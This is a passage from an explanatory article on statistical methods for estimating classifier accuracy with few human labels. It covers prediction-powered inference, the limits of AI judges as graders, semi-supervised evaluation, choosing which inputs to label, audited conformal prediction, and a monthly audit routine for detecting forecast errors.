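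$$\frac1n\operatorname{Var}(s-\lambda\hat p)=\frac1n\left(\sigma_s^2-2\lambda r\sigma_s\sigma_p+\lambda^2\sigma_p^2\right)$$

This is lowest at $\lambda=r\sigma_s/\sigma_p$, where it equals $\sigma_s^2(1-r^2)/n$. Using the labels alone gives a variance of $\sigma_s^2/n$, so with the forecasts, $n$ labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual results, each label is as informative as 1.1 labels used without forecasts. That number rises to about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and to 5.3 at 0.9. The gain is slightly smaller when unlabelled cases are limited. With a correlation of 0.6, 200 labels and 2,000 unlabelled cases, each label is as informative as 1.5. A constant error in the forecasts doesn't reduce the gain, because subtracting 8 points from every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged.

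For a calibrated predictor, $r^2$ is the variance of the forecasts divided by $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. The binning predictor described earlier gave 40 percent of new cases a forecast of 0.95, 40 percent a forecast of 0.80 and 20 percent a forecast of 0.55. If these forecasts are right, the correlation is only 0.37, and 200 labels combined with the forecasts give as precise an estimate as 232 labels alone. For a correlation of 0.6, the forecasts would need a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points instead of 15. A predictor can therefore forecast a batch's accuracy exactly and still save few labels.

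### The limit for AI judges

An AI judge's verdicts can replace the forecasts, but they need the same correction. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Models A and B also get those 80 right, plus 5 more for A and 15 more for B. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because B disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this reversal occurs whenever two-choice classifiers improve on the judge in this way. They also found that the ranking of ten leading models on the exam MMLU changed substantially when they graded the models against Llama-3-70B's answers, which were 79 percent right. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 10 points. Without further assumptions, its scores can reliably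 rank only models that are more than 20 points apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other.

Human labels remove this bias, and the judge's verdicts can reduce how many are needed. The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $r^2$ is at most 0.5. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it provides.

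Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so it makes as many mistakes as the model. Every answer it accepts is right, and half of the 200 it flags are wrong. The variance per case that remains after using the judge's verdicts is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, without the judge. Each label used with the judge is therefore worth 1.8 labels without it, and no judge with this error rate can do better for this model.

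If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it checks, at least half of the answers it flags as wrong are right. This is because the wrong answers it accepts count as mistakes for both the judge and the model. The judge's only other mistakes are the right answers it flags, and the model's only other mistakes are the wrong answers the judge flags. People still have to check the flagged answers to find the real errors.

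The theorem has several conditions:

- The judge agrees with the truth at least half of the time, but no more often than the model is right.
- People label a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts and the labels, not the content of the questions.
- The verdicts are yes or no. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition.

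A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises from two to four. The limit therefore matters most for the newest and strongest models, since an organisation that runs a small, cheap model can use a much stronger one as the judge. Some tasks are also easier to check than to do, which can make the judge more accurate.

Dorner and colleagues used real verdicts on MMLU to calculate how much a judge could at best reduce the number of human labels needed. The reduction stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged LLaMA2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor still stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative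 to the model's.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction, which includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. It can also allow these rates to differ between kinds of output.

### Combining several classifiers

Organisations often have several classifiers for one task. In *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) used this to evaluate the classifiers with only a few labels. Their method, *semi-supervised model evaluation* (SSME), collects every classifier's probabilities for each input and treats them as a mixture of patterns, one for each class.

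The method starts by guessing a label for each unlabelled input from the classifiers' average probabilities. It then alternates between estimating which patterns of probabilities are typical of each class and using these patterns to update the guessed labels. Inputs with human labels keep them throughout.

Suppose 30 percent of inputs are positive, and a particular pair of probabilities from two classifiers is four times as common among positive inputs as among negative ones. An input with this pair is positive with probability (0.3 × 4)/(0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or 63 percent. If the first classifier calls it positive and the second calls it negative, the first gets credit for 0.63 of a right answer and the second for 0.37. Averaging these credits over all inputs gives each classifier's estimated accuracy. Each input's probability of being positive can also help estimate AUROC or ECE.

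Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method on medical records, online comments, molecules and images, with 20 to 100 labelled inputs and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its estimation error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone and 2.4 times smaller than with the next best method. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so achieving the same reduction from labels alone would take about 26 times as many labels.

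This is consistent with the theorem about AI judges, because the theorem covers unbiased estimates from one judge that is no better than the model, while SSME combines several classifiers and can be biased. If all the classifiers confidently give the same wrong class to one kind of input, the guessed labels for those inputs will start out wrong, and the 20 human-labelled examples may include none of that kind to correct them. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, so labels from before a shift can't replace new ones.

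### Choosing which inputs to label

Taskazan and colleagues studied how to update an old test set after the inputs change. They added new labelled inputs in 40 small steps, and in some versions they removed an equal number of old ones each time. At each step, they refitted their binning predictor to the updated test set and used it to forecast accuracy on the new data. They also tried repeating or dropping records so that the test set matched the new mix of inputs.

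When an error of 5 to 6 points was acceptable, these methods needed 80 to 100 percent fewer new labels than measuring accuracy on the updated test set. In the 100 percent cases, the forecast was within that tolerance before anyone labelled a new input. Removing old records helped, and when the researchers did this, choosing the inputs on which the predictor was least certain worked no better than choosing at random.

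The savings look large partly because the comparison is weak. The updated test set still contained old records from a different mix, which distorted the accuracy measured on it. Labelling a random sample from the new batch avoids this distortion, and for a model with 80 percent accuracy, about 40 labels are enough to estimate accuracy with an average error of 5 points, without a predictor. The study also simulated its shifts by resampling, so its results, like the intervals above, don't account for concept shift.

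Choosing inputs carefully saves only a modest number of labels when the aim is to estimate overall accuracy. In the binning example, 200 labels spread across the three confidence bands in proportion to their size give as precise an estimate as 232 labels on randomly chosen inputs. Labelling more inputs from the bands where the outcome is less certain raises the equivalent to 256, if the past agreement rates still hold.

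The gain can be much larger when the aim is to find where a model fails. Ji and colleagues grouped inputs by the class the model predicted, and kept a probability distribution for each group's accuracy. They chose which inputs to label by *Thompson sampling*, which at each step draws a random accuracy for each group from that group's distribution. A person then labels a random input from the group with the lowest draw, and the result updates that group's distribution. Groups with few labels have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce low draws and get more labels, while groups that are clearly accurate soon stop getting them.

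On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Thompson sampling needed 9.3 percent of the 50,000 labels to find the class the model predicted least accurately, compared with 96.9 percent for random choice. On DBpedia, a collection of texts with only 14 classes, it needed 11.6 percent of the labels, compared with 8.0 percent for random choice.

Thompson sampling added little when estimating the accuracy of every class. Most of the improvement came from starting each class's distribution at the model's average confidence, with a weight of only two labels. With 200 labels for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this reduced the error from 30.7 to 15.0 points, and adding Thompson sampling left it at 15.3.

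### Using new labels to refit the predictor

Researchers can also use fresh labels to train a predictor of where the base model has started to fail. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) combined such a predictor with *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

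Standard conformal prediction gives each labelled case a score, which is high if the right label fits the base model's output poorly. It then finds the threshold that about 90 percent of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, it outputs the set of all labels whose scores are within the threshold. These sets are guaranteed to contain the right label about 90 percent of the time on average over all inputs, but they can contain it far less often for some kinds of input.

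In the audited version, half of the new labels train a performance predictor, called the *audit model*, and the other half determine the threshold. The prediction sets become larger where the audit model predicts that the base model will fail.

The researchers simulated a concept shift with five classes. The mix of inputs stayed the same, but in one region the correct labels became random. The table gives results with 1,000 new labels and a target of 90 percent. Hard inputs are those on which the base model is right at most half the time.

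| Method | Sets with the right label, all inputs | Sets with the right label, hard inputs | Average set size, hard inputs | Average set size, easy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 45% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Retrained base model | 90% | 68% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Audited, corrected probabilities | 90% | 84% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Audited, guarantees for groups | 92% | 90% | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The standard method met its target by including the right label for 99 percent of easy inputs. The retrained model had to relearn all five classes from the new labels, while the audit model only had to learn where the old answers had become unreliable. When labels are random, no model can narrow down the answer, so a set of four or five labels appropriately warns that a person needs to review the case.

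With only 200 new labels, the audited methods included the right label for 56 to 74 percent of hard inputs. The researchers say the main limitation is that the methods depend on a good audit model, a problem made worse by having to split the labels between training and calibration. They also found better coverage of unreliable inputs on real tissue images, where 10 percent of the new images came from another hospital.

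### How many labels reveal a five-point error

Suppose a predictor forecasts an accuracy of $p_0$, but the true accuracy is $p_1$. An organisation checks a random sample and raises an alarm if too few answers are right. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, it needs approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

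| Forecast accuracy | Labels to detect a 10-point overestimate | 5-point overestimate | 2-point overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 150 | 820 |
| 90% | 70 | 250 | 1,470 |
| 80% | 110 | 420 | 2,530 |

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the forecast error the audit should detect and hardly on the size of the batch, so an organisation with millions of cases needs to label only a small fraction of them. Small audits provide little reassurance. If the forecast accuracy is 90 percent and the true accuracy is 85 percent, an audit with 50 labels would detect the gap only about a third of the time.

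Prediction-powered inference can multiply these label counts by $1-r^2$, so a correlation of $r = 0.6$ would reduce 250 labels to 160. Planning for the full number is safer, because a predictor that has begun to fail may also have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### A checking routine

Suppose an organisation processes 10,000 cases a month and its predictor forecasts 90 percent accuracy. Each month, people label 250 cases chosen at random from all 10,000, including those the system handled without review. They record their own answer before seeing the model's. If the forecast is right, the model should match them on about 225 cases. The organisation raises an alarm if there are 217 or fewer matches. An alarm occurs about 6 percent of the time when the forecast is right and about 81 percent of the time when true accuracy is 85 percent.

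A random sample can miss a serious failure in a small group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases have high forecasts, averaging 95 percent, but a drift model flags them as new or other models give different answers. The random sample will contain only about 12 of them, so people label an extra 100 from this group. If the model is right on 70, the group's forecasts are 25 points too high, but this raises the forecast accuracy for the whole batch by only 1.25 points. The organisation should therefore send such cases to people even if the main audit raises no alarm. When it combines the two samples, it has to weight each group by its share of the batch.

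After an alarm in the main audit, the organisation replaces the forecast with the corrected estimate and labels another 250 randomly chosen cases. If the second sample also falls below the limit, it stops using the predictor. With monthly audits, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 50 percent, but the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm is about 4 percent. Requiring a second sample also lowers the chance of confirming a real error in any one month. That chance is about two in three for a 5-point overestimate and over 99 percent for a 10-point one.

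The organisation can then refit the predictor on the labels it has collected, but the new version has to pass an audit on labels that were not used to fit it. After some changes, such as a new version of the base model or a new list of official codes, the organisation should stop trusting the forecasts without waiting for an audit. A threshold with a guarantee, like the one for AI judges described earlier, also needs new calibration labels after such a change.
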